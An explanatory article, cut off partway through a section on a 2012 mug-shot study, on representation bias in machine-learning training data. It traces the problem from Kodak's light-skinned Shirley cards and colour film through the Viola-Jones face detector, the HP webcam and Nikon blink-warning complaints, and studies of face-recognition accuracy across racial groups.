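# Representation bias in training data and the Google Photos "gorillas" error

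## How a model's errors depend on who is in its training data

Representation bias occurs when a machine learning model's training data has too few examples of some group, or examples too much alike, for the model to learn to handle that group well. In image recognition, the usual result is that a system that works almost all the time for most people makes far more mistakes on people who were scarce in its training images. The problem began before computer vision, when manufacturers calibrated colour film on light skin. Its best-known case is the 2015 error in which Google Photos labelled photos of Black people "gorillas", though people still dispute how much scarce data contributed to it.

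### From labelled pictures to a label on the screen

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. Its developers collect training examples, each a picture paired with a label, and run a learning algorithm that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels, so they don't have to write rules for recognising each object. Given a new picture, the classifier computes a score for each label, and the product shows a label when its score passes a threshold. *Classification*, a chapter in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, writes this condition as r(x) > t, where r(x) is the score for picture x and t is the threshold.

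Developers can change the threshold without retraining the model. Raising it hides more wrong labels but also more correct ones. If the score is a true probability and both mistakes are equally harmful, the best threshold is one half. It should be higher when a wrong label does much more harm than a missing one. A higher threshold helps only if the wrong label has a low score, and a classifier can give a wrong label a very high score.

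To train the classifier, developers choose a loss function, which measures how far the model's output is from the label. The algorithm then searches for the internal numbers that minimize the average loss over all the training examples. Nothing in this procedure refers to groups of people. Each picture counts equally, so a group's influence on the finished classifier depends on how many pictures it has.

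### The average and the groups inside it

Group error is the share of mistakes a model makes on the members of one group. If every picture belongs to exactly one group, the overall error is a weighted sum:

overall error = Σ (share of the group × error on the group)

Suppose 95% of the training pictures show members of group A and 5% show members of group B, and the trained classifier gets 2% of new pictures of A wrong and 20% of new pictures of B. On test pictures in the same mix, its error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%, so its developers could truthfully advertise 97.1% accuracy. If the product is then released to a public that is half A and half B, the error rate becomes 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%, nearly four times as high, although the rate for each group hasn't changed.

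The same weights operate during training. In the 95/5 mix, one percentage point off A's error lowers the average by 0.95 points, and one point off B's error lowers it by 0.05. A change that helps A slightly can therefore win even if it hurts B badly, as with the second model here:

| | Error on A | Error on B | Average, 95/5 mix | Average, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 20% | 2.9% | 11% |
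| Model 2 | 1% | 35% | 2.7% | 18% |

Model 2 is better on the training mix but much worse for a public split evenly between the two groups. (Training minimises loss rather than a count of errors, but each group's weight is the same in either case.) Asiaee and Aryan (2026) give a medical example in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*. A minority makes up 10% of the patients in the training data, which comes from academic medical centres, but 30% of the patients in the region where the model will run, so standard training optimises for the wrong population. Their analysis also shows that this mismatch does no harm if the same predictor is best for both groups, because the mix then does not change what training aims for and there is no trade-off between the groups. It becomes a problem when the groups need different predictors and one model has to serve both.

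An overall error rate cannot reveal any of this. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, take the extreme case of a test set with 90 examples from one group and 10 from another. A system that gets all of the 90 right and all of the 10 wrong has an accuracy of 90%. Moritz Hardt made the same point in a 2014 essay, *How big data is unfair*: a 5% error might be spread evenly over everyone, or it might consist of a 50% error on one group and none on the rest. (For that the group has to be a tenth of the data.)

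The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting error separately for each group instead of only as an average. Readers can then compare the worst-group error, the highest among the groups examined, with the overall figure. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

Measuring a model's error separately for each group is hard to do well. If the test set includes only ten people from a group, one mistake changes that group's error rate by ten percentage points. Testing face identification only on pictures in which the software has already found a face leaves out everyone whose face it failed to find. Pictures of different groups may also differ in lighting or pose, so a gap in error rates has several possible explanations. Barocas and colleagues therefore regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory,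 meaning that they find gaps worth investigating but do not establish the cause.

### What representation bias covers

The term "representation bias" in its present sense owes much to Suresh and Guttag (2019), two computer scientists at MIT. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, they set out to replace the vague complaint that "data is biased" with a list of separate faults, each arising at a different stage of building and using a model. They define representation bias as occurring when the development sample under-represents part of the population and the model then fails to generalise well to some of the people it is used on.

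Representation bias can come from sampling the wrong population. Data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. It can also come from sampling the right population unevenly. For example, a data set on an infectious disease may contain only people who seemed ill enough to be sent for further tests.

Their remaining route involves no sampling mistake at all. Take a medical data set meant to cover adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. A perfect random sample will contain about 5% pregnant people. The model still has little to learn from in their case, and will probably be less reliable for them. An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), puts this formally: even when the distance between the training distribution and the true one is zero, so that there is no selection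 bias in the statistician's sense, representation bias can still occur. (The training distribution is the mix of inputs, with their frequencies, from which the training examples come.)

A representative data set, one that mirrors the population exactly, can still hold too few members of a small group. How well a model learns about a group depends more on the number and variety of the group's examples than on whether its share matches a census. A group that makes up 5% of the population will have about 50 members in a random sample of 1,000 people and about 50,000 in a sample of a million. Even 50,000 pictures may teach a model little about how the same people look in a dim kitchen if every picture was taken in one studio under the same lamps.

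A shortage of examples from one group is easy to confuse with faults in the labels or measurements. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with two invented colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her heart-attack detector misses more cases in women than in men. It improves when she retrains it with more records of women who had heart attacks. Her co-worker's model rates job applicants from their résumés and gives women lower ratings. He also adds more women to the data, but this doesn't help. His labels are ratings by human assessors, and if the assessors marked women down, the new examples have the same bias. Suresh and Guttag call this measurement bias, which occurs when the recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the thing of interest, or a worse stand-in for one group than for another. The same problem can occur in images if a camera records one group's faces with little detail,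 and adding more pictures from that camera will not restore the missing detail.

Wrong labels can make a model less accurate for a group even when the number of examples stays the same. Jones and Glocker (2025) report experiments on medical images that show this in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. They took eleven pairings of a data set with a patient attribute such as age, sex or race, and in each they relabelled a random 25% of one group's diseased patients as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the clean ones, and tested all of them on clean data. The effect depended on how easily a classifier could tell the groups apart from the image alone. When the groups were hard to distinguish, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the model learned one rule for everybody and the other group's correct labels kept it roughly right. But if the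 difference was easy to detect, as with sex in chest X-rays, the model could learn a separate, wrong rule for the mislabelled group, and that group's accuracy dropped. An auditor who saw only the final error rates could easily have blamed a shortage of images, although the group had as many as before.

### When the users differ from the training pictures

The half-and-half public in the worked example is a case of distribution shift, which is any difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. It is a special case because only the proportions changed.

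*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten data sets for testing models under realistic shifts, describes the data as a mixture. Each group or setting d has its own distribution of examples, P_d, and a weight, q_d, and the training distribution is the sum of q_d × P_d over all d. In a subpopulation shift, the weights change but each P_d stays the same, so the same groups appear in different proportions. In a domain shift, the inputs change, for example because the pictures were taken with another camera, in another country or under different lighting.

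Subpopulation shift and domain shift affect a trained model differently. A pure subpopulation shift changes only the proportions of the groups, so it can change the model's weighted average error but not its error on any one group. If a group's error is clearly higher in use than in testing, either something besides the proportions has changed or the test pictures didn't represent the group well. A domain shift can raise the error on every group. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, report an example from Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides used for tumour detection. A model with standard training reached 95.2% accuracy on slides from the three hospitals that supplied its training data, but 78.3% on slides from a fourth. Hospitals differ in how they stain and collect tissue, so cues that worked at the first three can mislead the model at another.

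Real cases often combine settings that are scarce in the training data with settings that are absent from it. One WILDS task is to recognise land use in satellite images. Some regions are much scarcer than others in the training data, and the test images come from later years. Accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Koh and colleagues also point out that the distinction blurs when a setting appears very rarely in the training data. If a photo app's training set holds only a dozen pictures of some group, the group is formally represented, but the app's first thousand users from that group may in practice amount to a new domain.

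### Why the scarce group does worse

The worked example used an assumed error of 20% on group B and varied only the mix of users. Why is the error higher for a group that is scarce in the training data, and how does it change if the training mix changes too?

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reports a simulation using tables of numbers, not images. Two majority groups each made up 45% of the training data and two minority groups 5% each, while all four were equally common in the test data. Accuracy averaged over the groups was about 66%, but accuracy on the worst group was about 31%. As the majority groups' share of the training data grew, the worst group's accuracy fell faster than the average. So changing the training mix changes the error rates within groups, which a change of users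 alone cannot do.

TabPFN, the model used in the simulation, predicts the label of a new case by weighting labelled training cases. For a typical majority case, 97% of the weight fell on examples from its own group, compared with 23% for a typical minority case. The model therefore classified minority members largely from examples of people outside their group.

Underrepresentation in training data does harm only where the groups follow different patterns. Hardt gives the example of a social network that tries to tell real names from fake ones. Among white Americans, a name that nobody else has is a sign of a fake account, but in some ethnic groups real names are often unique. A model that learns its rule from the majority can therefore mistake the minority's real names for fake ones. If the groups were alike, he notes, extra examples of either could improve the model for both.

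A related failure occurs in image models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits often used to test whether a model can identify blond hair. It contains very few blond men, so a model can do well by treating a male face as evidence against blondness. Li and colleagues explain that once this shortcut fits most of the pictures, the loss on those pictures flattens out and little remains to push the model towards using hair colour. The model tends to memorise the few exceptions instead. Standard training gave 92.4% accuracy overall but 50.5% on the group with the lowest accuracy, about the same as random guessing.

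Scarce data is only one reason a model can make more errors on one group than another. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) name two common explanations for unequal accuracy: samples that are too small or skewed, and outcomes that the available information cannot predict well. Adding more examples helps mainly with the first. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible predictor, built on fully representative data, will generally perform unequally when the groups' data differ. They add that if the test data are a skewed selection, group-by-group results may be invalid unless the evaluator knows how the selection worked.

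A gap in error rates between groups does not show what caused it. The direct test is to change the number of examples of one group in the training data and see whether the model's error rate for that group changes. It often does, and *Representation Matters* (2021) treats the make-up of the training data as fundamental to a model that works for everyone. But *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports data sets and models in which a group's share of the training data made no difference to the model's results for that group.

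## Colour film and the light-skinned reference card, 1940s to 1990s

Colour photography had a similar problem decades before anyone trained a classifier on faces. In the second half of the twentieth century, photo labs around the world adjusted their printing machines using a printed reference portrait called a Shirley card, which technicians used to judge colour and density (how dark a print is). For most of that time, the card showed a light-skinned woman. Pictures of people with dark skin often lost most of the detail in their faces. Photographers, scholars and former Kodak staff still disagree about whether the card, the film or the person taking the picture was to blame.

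### Where skin tone entered the process

Colour film is a strip of plastic coated with an emulsion, which consists of several layers of light-sensitive chemicals that each respond to a different part of the spectrum. Rosie Cima explains in an article for Priceonomics that the emulsion's make-up partly fixes the film's colour balance, and that developing and printing determine the rest. So the manufacturer makes the first decisions about how skin will look. Henning (2024), in *Photography's Other Sensitivities*, describes dyes as the main tool for this. Early emulsions responded mostly to blue light, and the dyes extended their response towards yellow and red.

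In a 1985 essay on colour movie film, which Henning quotes, Brian Winston argued that Kodak's chemists set out in the 1930s to make "already pleasing (Caucasian) flesh tones more pleasing than they are in nature". He took the idea of pleasing flesh tones from a 1939 industry text rather than coining it himself. Film designed for this purpose could succeed on light skin and still render brown skin badly.

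The photographer then sets the exposure, which is the amount of light that reaches the film. Light meters are calibrated for a surface that reflects 18% of the light, a tone known as mid-grey. In *Reading the Light Right*, an article on filming Asian actors, Sung (2020) describes how cinematographers learn to use a light meter. White skin is about one stop brighter than mid-grey (a stop is a doubling or halving of the light), and standard manuals treat this as one of the few constants in the job. Cinematographers take a reading from a white face and open the lens by one stop. If they follow the same rule for a face that reflects 6% of the light, that face comes out as bright as the white one, and everything around it is six times too bright.

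Finally, a lab makes a print from the negative. The 99% Invisible podcast episode *Shirley Cards* describes how labs set up their machines for this step. Kodak sent them a print of the card and negatives of the same picture. A technician printed a negative, compared the result with Kodak's print, and changed the machine's settings if the colours were off. When the two matched, the lab ran its customers' film through the machine, hundreds of rolls a day. A darker face might have needed different settings, but most one-hour labs offered fast, cheap prints and didn't adjust for it.

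### Two faces and one exposure

Lancaster's *DSLR Cinema* (2011) gives typical reflectances of 36% for a white face, 16% for a brown face and 10% for a black one. Each stop is a doubling of light, so 36% and 10% differ by log₂ 3.6, or about 1.8 stops. The cinematographer Geoff Boyle learned a similar rule of thumb from the fashion photographer Terence Donovan, who always treated Afro-Caribbean skin as two stops under. Some faces are darker than the typical 10%, and a face that reflects 6% is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 stops, darker than one that reflects 36%.

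A picture can show detail in both faces only if their tones fall within its dynamic range, the span from the darkest to the brightest tone in which it still shows detail. Suppose that a print shows detail from two stops below mid-grey to two stops above, and that light from one side leaves the shadowed half of each face with two stops less light. Both figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The table gives the brightness of each half-face in stops above or below mid-grey.

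| | Exposure set for mid-grey | Lens opened by 1.6 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Light face, lit half | +1.0 | +2.6 (washed out) |
| Light face, shadowed half | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Dark face, lit half | −1.6 | 0 |
| Dark face, shadowed half | −3.6 (black) | −2.0 |

The first exposure loses half of the dark face, and the second keeps the dark face but loses half of the light one. No exposure in between works either, because the two faces together cover 4.6 stops and the print can hold only four. A single face covers two stops, so a photographer who photographs each person alone has a margin for error, called the exposure latitude, of one stop in either direction before detail is lost.

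A contributor to *White skin bias in old stock film*, a thread on a forum for film photographers, recalled a group of violin students whose faces could not all be exposed well in one photograph. An exposure that suited the fairest student left only the darkest student's teeth visible. One that suited him would have reduced her face to two dots for eyes. The limit applied equally to both students, but the photographer and the lab chose whose face to get right, and the other lost detail.

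### The card's date and its first model

Accounts of the card's origin differ by at least a decade. Ray DeMoulin, who ran Kodak's photo technology division, gave one in GBH's radio report *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014). Kodak sold almost all the colour film in the United States and printed its customers' pictures, until the federal government stepped in to break up the monopoly in 1954. Independent labs then needed equipment, so DeMoulin's team developed a small printer, the S5, and sent it out with a kit for checking the colours. All the prints in the kit showed Shirley Page, a studio model for Kodak's new products. Later models had other names, but technicians still called each of them "the Shirley".

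Lorna Roth, a communication scholar at Concordia University in Montreal who has studied the cards extensively, dates the first card to the 1940s. In *A Matter of Skin* (2016), an essay for the Brazilian magazine *Revista ZUM*, she writes that the model was probably an office worker at a Kodak research centre or the wife of an employee. In Brown's forum thread *Kodak's Shirley*, one member had read that the original model was a blonde, and thought she wore a red evening dress.

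DeMoulin gives the strongest account of the card that labs received. He oversaw the work, he names the model, and the 1954 settlement explains why outside labs suddenly needed a common standard. But he was recalling events from about sixty years earlier, and the reporters searched for Page for months without finding her. If Kodak also used similar portraits in its own labs in the 1940s, both dates would be right, but that has not been settled.

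### School photographs, chocolate and furniture

Roth's interest began in 1995, when a dealer in industrial machines complained to her about a Kodak photo-processing lab he had bought. Whatever settings he tried, dark skin came out muddy or ashen, or so black that only eyes and teeth showed detail. Kodak's documentation did not mention that customers might have different skin tones. Roth later interviewed technical and artistic staff at Kodak and at television networks in six countries, and much of what people now repeat about the cards comes from those interviews.

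The earliest complaints in her history came from parents. In the 1950s Kodak had a contract for school graduation photographs in Rochester, New York, its home city. When dark- and light-skinned children were photographed together, the darker children's faces showed no contours and the lighter children were overexposed. Portraits of individual children were much better because photographers knew how to compensate. Ramirez (2020), in *How 20th Century Camera Film Captured a Snapshot of American Bias*, dates the mothers' complaints to the 1960s and connects them with the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation, after which more children of different races sat side by side in class photographs.

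Kodak did not change its film in response. Earl Kage, a former manager of its research studios, told Roth that black skin had never been "addressed as a serious problem that I knew of at the time". According to the Kodak executives she interviewed, pressure came in the mid-1960s and 1970s from two large professional customers. A chocolate company could not get advertisements that showed the difference between milk, bittersweet and dark chocolate, and furniture makers could not get photographs that showed stains and wood grains accurately. Kodak also wanted to compete with Fuji in Japan. Its staff tested new emulsions by photographing chocolate.

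Better film followed in stages. Roth describes Veri-Color III, from the early 1980s, as a professional film for weddings, where one picture has to show both a white gown and a black tuxedo. The consumer film Gold Max came in the 1990s. Richard Wien, who managed the laboratory responsible for it, told Roth in 1997 that it could "photograph the details of a dark horse in low light". Roth suspects this was code for dark skin. Later accounts by Ramirez, Lewis (2019), in *The Racial Bias Built Into Photography*, and others state her suspicion as fact. Cima applies the phrase to a different film, from 1986.

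Roth dates Kodak's first multiracial cards to 1996 and 1997. They showed three women, one African, one Caucasian and one Asian, though Roth finds all three rather pale. Lewis reproduces one of the cards with the date 1995, from an image that Roth supplied, so the start date is uncertain by a year or so. Labs were slow to give up their old cards, and digital photography soon made both kinds unnecessary.

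### How much of it was the film?

In a 2009 article that Priceonomics quotes, Roth argues that emulsions "could have been designed initially with more sensitivity" to yellow, brown and reddish skin if the designers had recognised the need for a wider dynamic range. She told 99% Invisible that people at Kodak had instead thought that physics dictated what film could do.

Many photographers also reject the claim that film was racially biased. A cinematographer with decades of experience wrote in *White skin bias in old stock film* that he would have known about any such bias and would have kept separate stocks for white and black actors. He blamed bad exposure, development and printing. Another contributor thought that the negatives of mixed groups probably held all the detail, but that the printing paper lost it because it had a narrower range. A lab could recover the detail by exposing different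 parts of the print for different times, but not at the price of a school photograph. A reader of the 99% Invisible article accepted that the cards were biased but considered metering a separate issue. He pointed out that automatic cameras aim for neutral grey, so they misexpose very light and very dark faces for the same reason that they misexpose white beaches and night scenes.

Exposure alone is enough to explain some of the bad pictures. The photographer Ibarionex Perello remembers school portraits from the 1970s in South Los Angeles in which the darker children's features vanished into shadow. Each child sat alone, so the film could have captured the face at the right exposure. Perello thinks the photographer took one light reading and used it all day. A South African graduation photographer avoided the problem with ordinary equipment by setting up two cameras at every spot, one for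 lighter and one for darker skin, according to a nephew's comment on the 99% Invisible article. Advice on correcting for dark subjects was already in print in 1952, when Movie Makers, a magazine for amateurs, told its readers to give them more exposure than the meter showed.

The chocolate is harder to explain this way. Advertising photographers work under controlled lights and can repeat a shot until the exposure is right. If they still could not separate milk chocolate from dark, the problem was in the film or the printing materials. Kodak then improved its emulsions, which is good evidence for Roth's claim that chemists could change them, at least by the 1970s. It does not show that they could have done so in the 1940s. Henning agrees with Winston that cultural values shaped film, but argues that these values explain only part of the result, because emulsions also behaved in ways that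 chemists and photographers struggled to control.

Some of the better-known evidence of racial bias in colour film is weak. Jean-Luc Godard refused to shoot on Kodak stock in Mozambique in the late 1970s and called it racist, but that was his opinion rather than the result of a test. The artists Adam Broomberg and Oliver Chanarin tried old Kodak film on a trip to Gabon. According to Cho, in *Darkroom Material*, the stock had long expired and produced one successful picture, so the failures may be due as much to the film's age as to its design. The director Steve McQueen has said that Sidney Poitier sweats in *In the Heat of the Night* (1967) because the crew lit him so heavily to suit the film stock, but Sung reports that the cinematographer, Haskell Wexler, reduced the light on Poitier.

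A former Kodak engineer wrote in the first of the forum threads that Kodak's test photographs in the 1960s and 1970s included up to three skin types at once, so that a single printer setting could suit them all. He posted an example with the faces hidden. Another member replied that the three women looked almost the same shade, and the engineer conceded that it was not the best example. Jim Lyon, who joined Kodak's research laboratories in the 1970s, told GBH that the company knew the all-white cards were a problem, and that he began using black models heavily in tests. If both men are right, Kodak was testing film on several skin tones about twenty years before it sent labs a card that showed them.

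None of this requires hostile intent. Roth rejects the idea of a conspiracy and writes that the designers had a low level of awareness. PhotoShelter's *Color Film was Built for White People. Can Film Be Racist?* (2015) describes the fault as a technical bias towards the main market. That is a reasonable account of the 1950s, when, by Roth's estimate, most camera buyers were white. It fits the 1980s less well. Everard Williams Jr., who worked in a one-hour lab then, remembers that "the demographic was everybody". By that time Kodak was using the light-skinned card out of habit and had the means to change it. The case for bias is therefore strongest for the card, fairly strong for the emulsions of the 1960s and 1970s, and unsettled for the earliest colour films.

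### Polaroid's ID-2 in South Africa

Polaroid's ID-2 camera is often cited as proof that manufacturers knew how to photograph dark skin when a customer wanted it. The camera had a button that boosted the flash, and South Africa's apartheid government used it to photograph black citizens for the passbooks that controlled their movements. An American Polaroid employee discovered the trade in 1970, and workers put up flyers reading "Polaroid Imprisons Black People in 60 Seconds", the time the camera took to produce a picture. Polaroid withdrew from South Africa in 1977 after a boycott campaign.

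The purpose of the button is less certain than its use. Cho, citing two earlier writers, describes the flash as a deliberate modification to light black people's features. Broomberg, whom Priceonomics quotes, believed that Polaroid designed the button for this purpose because, he said, black skin absorbs 42% more light and the button boosted the flash by exactly 42%.

Lancaster's reflectances roughly support the first number. A face that reflects 10% of the light absorbs 90%, and one that reflects 36% absorbs 64%, so the darker face absorbs about 41% more. But film records reflected light, so the flash would have to be 3.6 times as strong to make the darker face as bright in the picture as the lighter one. That is a gap of 1.8 stops, and a 42% boost is only half a stop. The boost would have helped with dark skin, and Polaroid may have intended it to, but the matching percentages do not prove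 that intent. Half a stop is also a common size for an all-purpose exposure correction.

### Calibration and training compared

A technician who used a Shirley card with a white face set the printing machine to that face and then checked it against the same face. Even a perfect match with Kodak's print did not show how a dark face would come out, so the failure went unseen until customers opened their envelopes. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on pictures that nearly all show one group, and tests it only on that group, cannot tell how well it works on others.

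Bob Shanebrook, who worked at Kodak, recalls in Brown's thread that the company carefully made thousands of the negatives, including deliberately over- and underexposed versions. Making more of them did not help, because they varied in exposure but not in skin tone. Similarly, thousands of training pictures from one studio may show many different faces, all under the same lighting.

The comparison holds only up to the check, because the two systems are corrected differently. A technician turned a few dials for colour and density, and the new settings applied to every picture. A classifier has far more numbers to adjust and can learn different rules for different kinds of picture, so extra examples of group B may lower its error for that group without raising it for others. Adding a second face to the card only lets the technician see a failure that the old card hid. If no setting suits both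 faces, someone still has to choose between them. In the early 1990s, designers at Philips avoided that choice for television with a prototype camera that, according to Roth, stored two skin-tone settings, one for darker and one for lighter skin. Until then, studios had sometimes filmed the actress Whoopi Goldberg and a pale interviewer with separate cameras and merged the pictures electronically.

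A group that is rare in the training data still has a small influence on the model, but a group missing from the reference card had no influence on the printer settings, however many customers belonged to it.

A better card could not restore detail that the film never recorded, which is a case of measurement bias. Digital sensors have eased that limit with their wider range, but references with few skin tones outlasted the Shirley card. Borek, Limbocker and Monk (2026), in *Validation of Skin Tone Test Charts with Real Human Data*, note that the ColorChecker, a 1976 chart that engineers still use widely to test cameras, has 24 colour patches, of which two represent skin, one light and one dark. Phone makers have paid much attention to tuning their cameras for skin tones between and beyond those two only in the past decade.

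## Face detectors and scraped photo collections, 2001 to 2014

In the 2000s, manufacturers began to sell cameras and webcams with software that finds faces, so the camera can focus on a face or turn to follow it. Unlike photo labs, which had adjusted a few dials to match one portrait, developers trained this software on thousands of example faces, so its errors could depend on whose faces those were as well as on the light. Complaints about an HP webcam and a Nikon camera made the problem widely known but could not separate the two causes. Experiments on face matching came closer to separating them.

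### How the Viola-Jones detector finds a face

Viola and Jones (2001) described the best-known face detector of the period in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*. The detector works on greyscale images. It slides a square window over the image at many positions and sizes, and classifies each window as containing a face or not.

The decision depends on differences in brightness between rectangles. In the simplest case, the program adds up the pixel values in one rectangle and subtracts the total for the rectangle next to it. A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows more than 180,000 such comparisons, so the learning algorithm AdaBoost selects the useful ones. For every comparison, it finds the threshold that misclassifies the fewest training examples, then keeps the comparison with the lowest error. It gives more weight to the examples that this comparison misclassified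 and repeats the search. The first comparison it selected was between the eyes and the upper cheeks, because the eye region is often darker. The second was between the eyes and the bridge of the nose.

Viola and Jones arranged the 6,061 chosen comparisons in a cascade of 38 stages. The first stage makes one comparison and the second makes ten. The program discards a window as soon as it fails a stage, so most windows need very little computation. The detector could process 15 small pictures a second on an ordinary computer of the time.

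A cascade can turn a small disadvantage into a large one, because a face has to pass every stage. Suppose each stage passes 99.8% of one group's faces and 99% of another's, and the failures are independent. A 38-stage detector would then find 93% of the first group's faces (0.998³⁸) but only 68% of the second's (0.99³⁸).

AdaBoost uses the example faces to select each stage's comparisons. Developers then lower the stage's threshold until it passes nearly all the faces in a separate set of labelled pictures. If that set has few dark faces in dim light, a stage can reject many such faces and still meet its target. AdaBoost gives difficult examples extra weight, which helps a scarce group somewhat, but only if the training data include it.

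Viola and Jones trained their detector on 4,916 faces from a random crawl of the web. They did not report the faces' race or skin tone, or break down the detector's results by group. The detector found between 76.1% and 93.9% of the 507 faces in a standard test, depending on how many false detections the threshold allowed.

### What brightness normalisation can repair

Pixel values run from 0 for black to 255 for white. A light face in good light might have cheeks at 180 and eyes at 100, a difference of 80. A dark face in poor light might have cheeks at 45 and eyes at 25, a difference of 20. A detector that requires a difference of at least 40 would accept the first face and reject the second, even though the cheeks are 1.8 times as bright as the eyes in both.

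Viola and Jones dealt with this by dividing the differences by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the brightness varies within the window. If eyes and cheeks each fill half the window, the standard deviation is half the difference in brightness between them, which is 40 for the light face and 10 for the dark one. Both faces then score 2.0. This normalisation fully corrects for uniform dimming, whatever its cause.

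It works less well if the window also includes something bright. In the last two rows of this invented example, a background with a value of 220 fills a fifth of the window, and eyes and cheeks share the rest equally.

| | Cheeks | Eyes | Difference | Standard deviation | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light face, good light | 180 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Dark face, poor light | 45 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
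| Light face, good light, bright background | 180 | 100 | 80 | 48 | 1.7 |
| Dark face, poor light, bright background | 45 | 25 | 20 | 75 | 0.3 |

The background hardly affects the light face's score, but it reduces the dark face's score by more than four fifths. More training pictures of dark faces against bright backgrounds could help the algorithm choose comparisons and thresholds that work for such faces. But if the shadows were so deep that the camera recorded the eyes and the cheeks at the same brightness of 20, more pictures could not help, because there would be no difference to detect.

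### The HP webcam and the Nikon blink warning

In December 2009 a YouTube video showed two colleagues trying out the webcam of an HP MediaSmart computer. Laptop Mag's *HP Face Tracking Software Not Racist, Just Contrast Challenged* reported that they worked in an electronics store. The webcam followed Wanda Zamen, who is white, but not Desi Cryer, who is Black. "I think my blackness is interfering with the computer's ability to follow me," Cryer said in the video, according to the Indianapolis radio station WTLC (2009).

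In a statement printed in Gizmodo's *HP Face-Tracking Webcams Don't Recognize Black People*, HP replied that its software used "standard algorithms" to measure the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose. It said the camera might have difficulty if the person was not lit well enough from the front. HP's description closely matches the first two comparisons in the Viola-Jones detector, but the company did not name its detector or describe the faces used to train it.

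Consumer Reports, an American product-testing magazine, then tried the webcam itself. It found that the software needed light from the front and that people with darker skin seemed to have to sit closer, according to Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Tests "Racist" HP Webcam* (2009). Simple optics would predict this. A typical dark face needs 3.6 times as much light as a typical light one to look equally bright, and light from a small lamp beside the screen weakens with the square of the distance, so a person with the darker face would have to sit at 1/√3.6, or about 53%, of the other person's distance. (Sitting closer also makes the face larger in the picture, which may help the detector too.)

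The retest supports HP's explanation, but that explanation is incomplete. Cryer and Zamen used the same camera in the same store, so the lighting mattered only in combination with skin tone. A product that needs better light for some customers still works less well for them. Neither the video nor the retest shows whether a different training set would have helped. It is also unclear whether one would have helped in the later case of Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist whose face a detector found only when she wore a white mask.

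Some Nikon compact cameras warned the photographer if someone in the picture seemed to have blinked. Joz Wang, a Taiwanese-American blogger, complained in 2009 that her family's camera kept displaying "Did someone blink?" when their eyes were open, and Time magazine brought the case to a wide audience in January 2010. Poor light is a less likely explanation here, because the camera had already found the face. A blink detector judges how open an eye is, and developers could easily cause this error by setting its threshold mostly on people with wider eye openings.

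But that is a guess about Nikon's methods, and one family's experience doesn't establish an error rate. Nikon is a Japanese company, so it could easily have tested the camera on Asian faces. A single threshold might also fail, no matter how many faces the developers used, if one person's open eye looks like another person's half-closed eye.

### Algorithms from East Asia and from Western countries

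A face detector only finds faces. A face-matching algorithm computes a similarity score for two photographs and classifies them as showing the same person if the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

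Psychologists have long known that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, which they call the other-race effect. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2011), Phillips, Jiang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in software. They used 13 algorithms from a 2006 US government test, five from China, Japan and Korea and eight from France, Germany and the United States. They put the algorithms' scores on a common scale and added them up within each group to make one East Asian and one Western algorithm.

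In the first experiment, both algorithms compared photos taken under studio lighting with photos taken in places such as corridors. The experiment used about 205,000 pairs of East Asian faces and 3.4 million pairs of Caucasian faces, all of people aged 18 to 35. At the low false positive rates that security systems need, the East Asian algorithm was more accurate on East Asian faces and the Western algorithm on Caucasian faces.

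This reversal is better evidence than a simple gap between groups, which could come from poor lighting or from one group's faces being harder to tell apart. Both algorithms received the same photographs, so something about the algorithms themselves must have differed for each to do better than the other on one group.

The second, much smaller experiment used 40 pairs from each group, matched for sex and age, and measured accuracy over all possible thresholds. Both algorithms now did better on Caucasian faces, but the gap was far larger for the Western one. The 26 students who judged the same pairs showed the usual other-race effect, but their accuracy varied less with the race of the faces than the algorithms' did.

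Different training data are the obvious explanation, but Phillips and colleagues could not check it because developers had submitted finished programs without their training sets. All the research groups had taken part in an earlier competition whose data were 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian, and they probably trained on those faces. The East Asian developers may have added more East Asian faces, which would explain why their algorithm did well on both groups. But the country of development is only a stand-in for training data, since developers in different countries may also have designed or tuned their algorithms differently.

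The size of a gap also depends on the threshold. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) reports that four algorithms all needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces than for Caucasian faces to produce the same rate of false positives. With one threshold for everybody, they would therefore have confused different East Asian people with each other more often than different Caucasian people.

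### Changing the training group

Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012) changed the training data themselves, which Phillips could not do. For *Face Recognition Performance* they used 102,942 police mug shots from Pinellas County, Florida, two of each person. The county took the photos with controlled lighting against a grey background, so they varied much less than webcam images. Most demographic groups had about 8,000 people for training and another 8,000 for testing.

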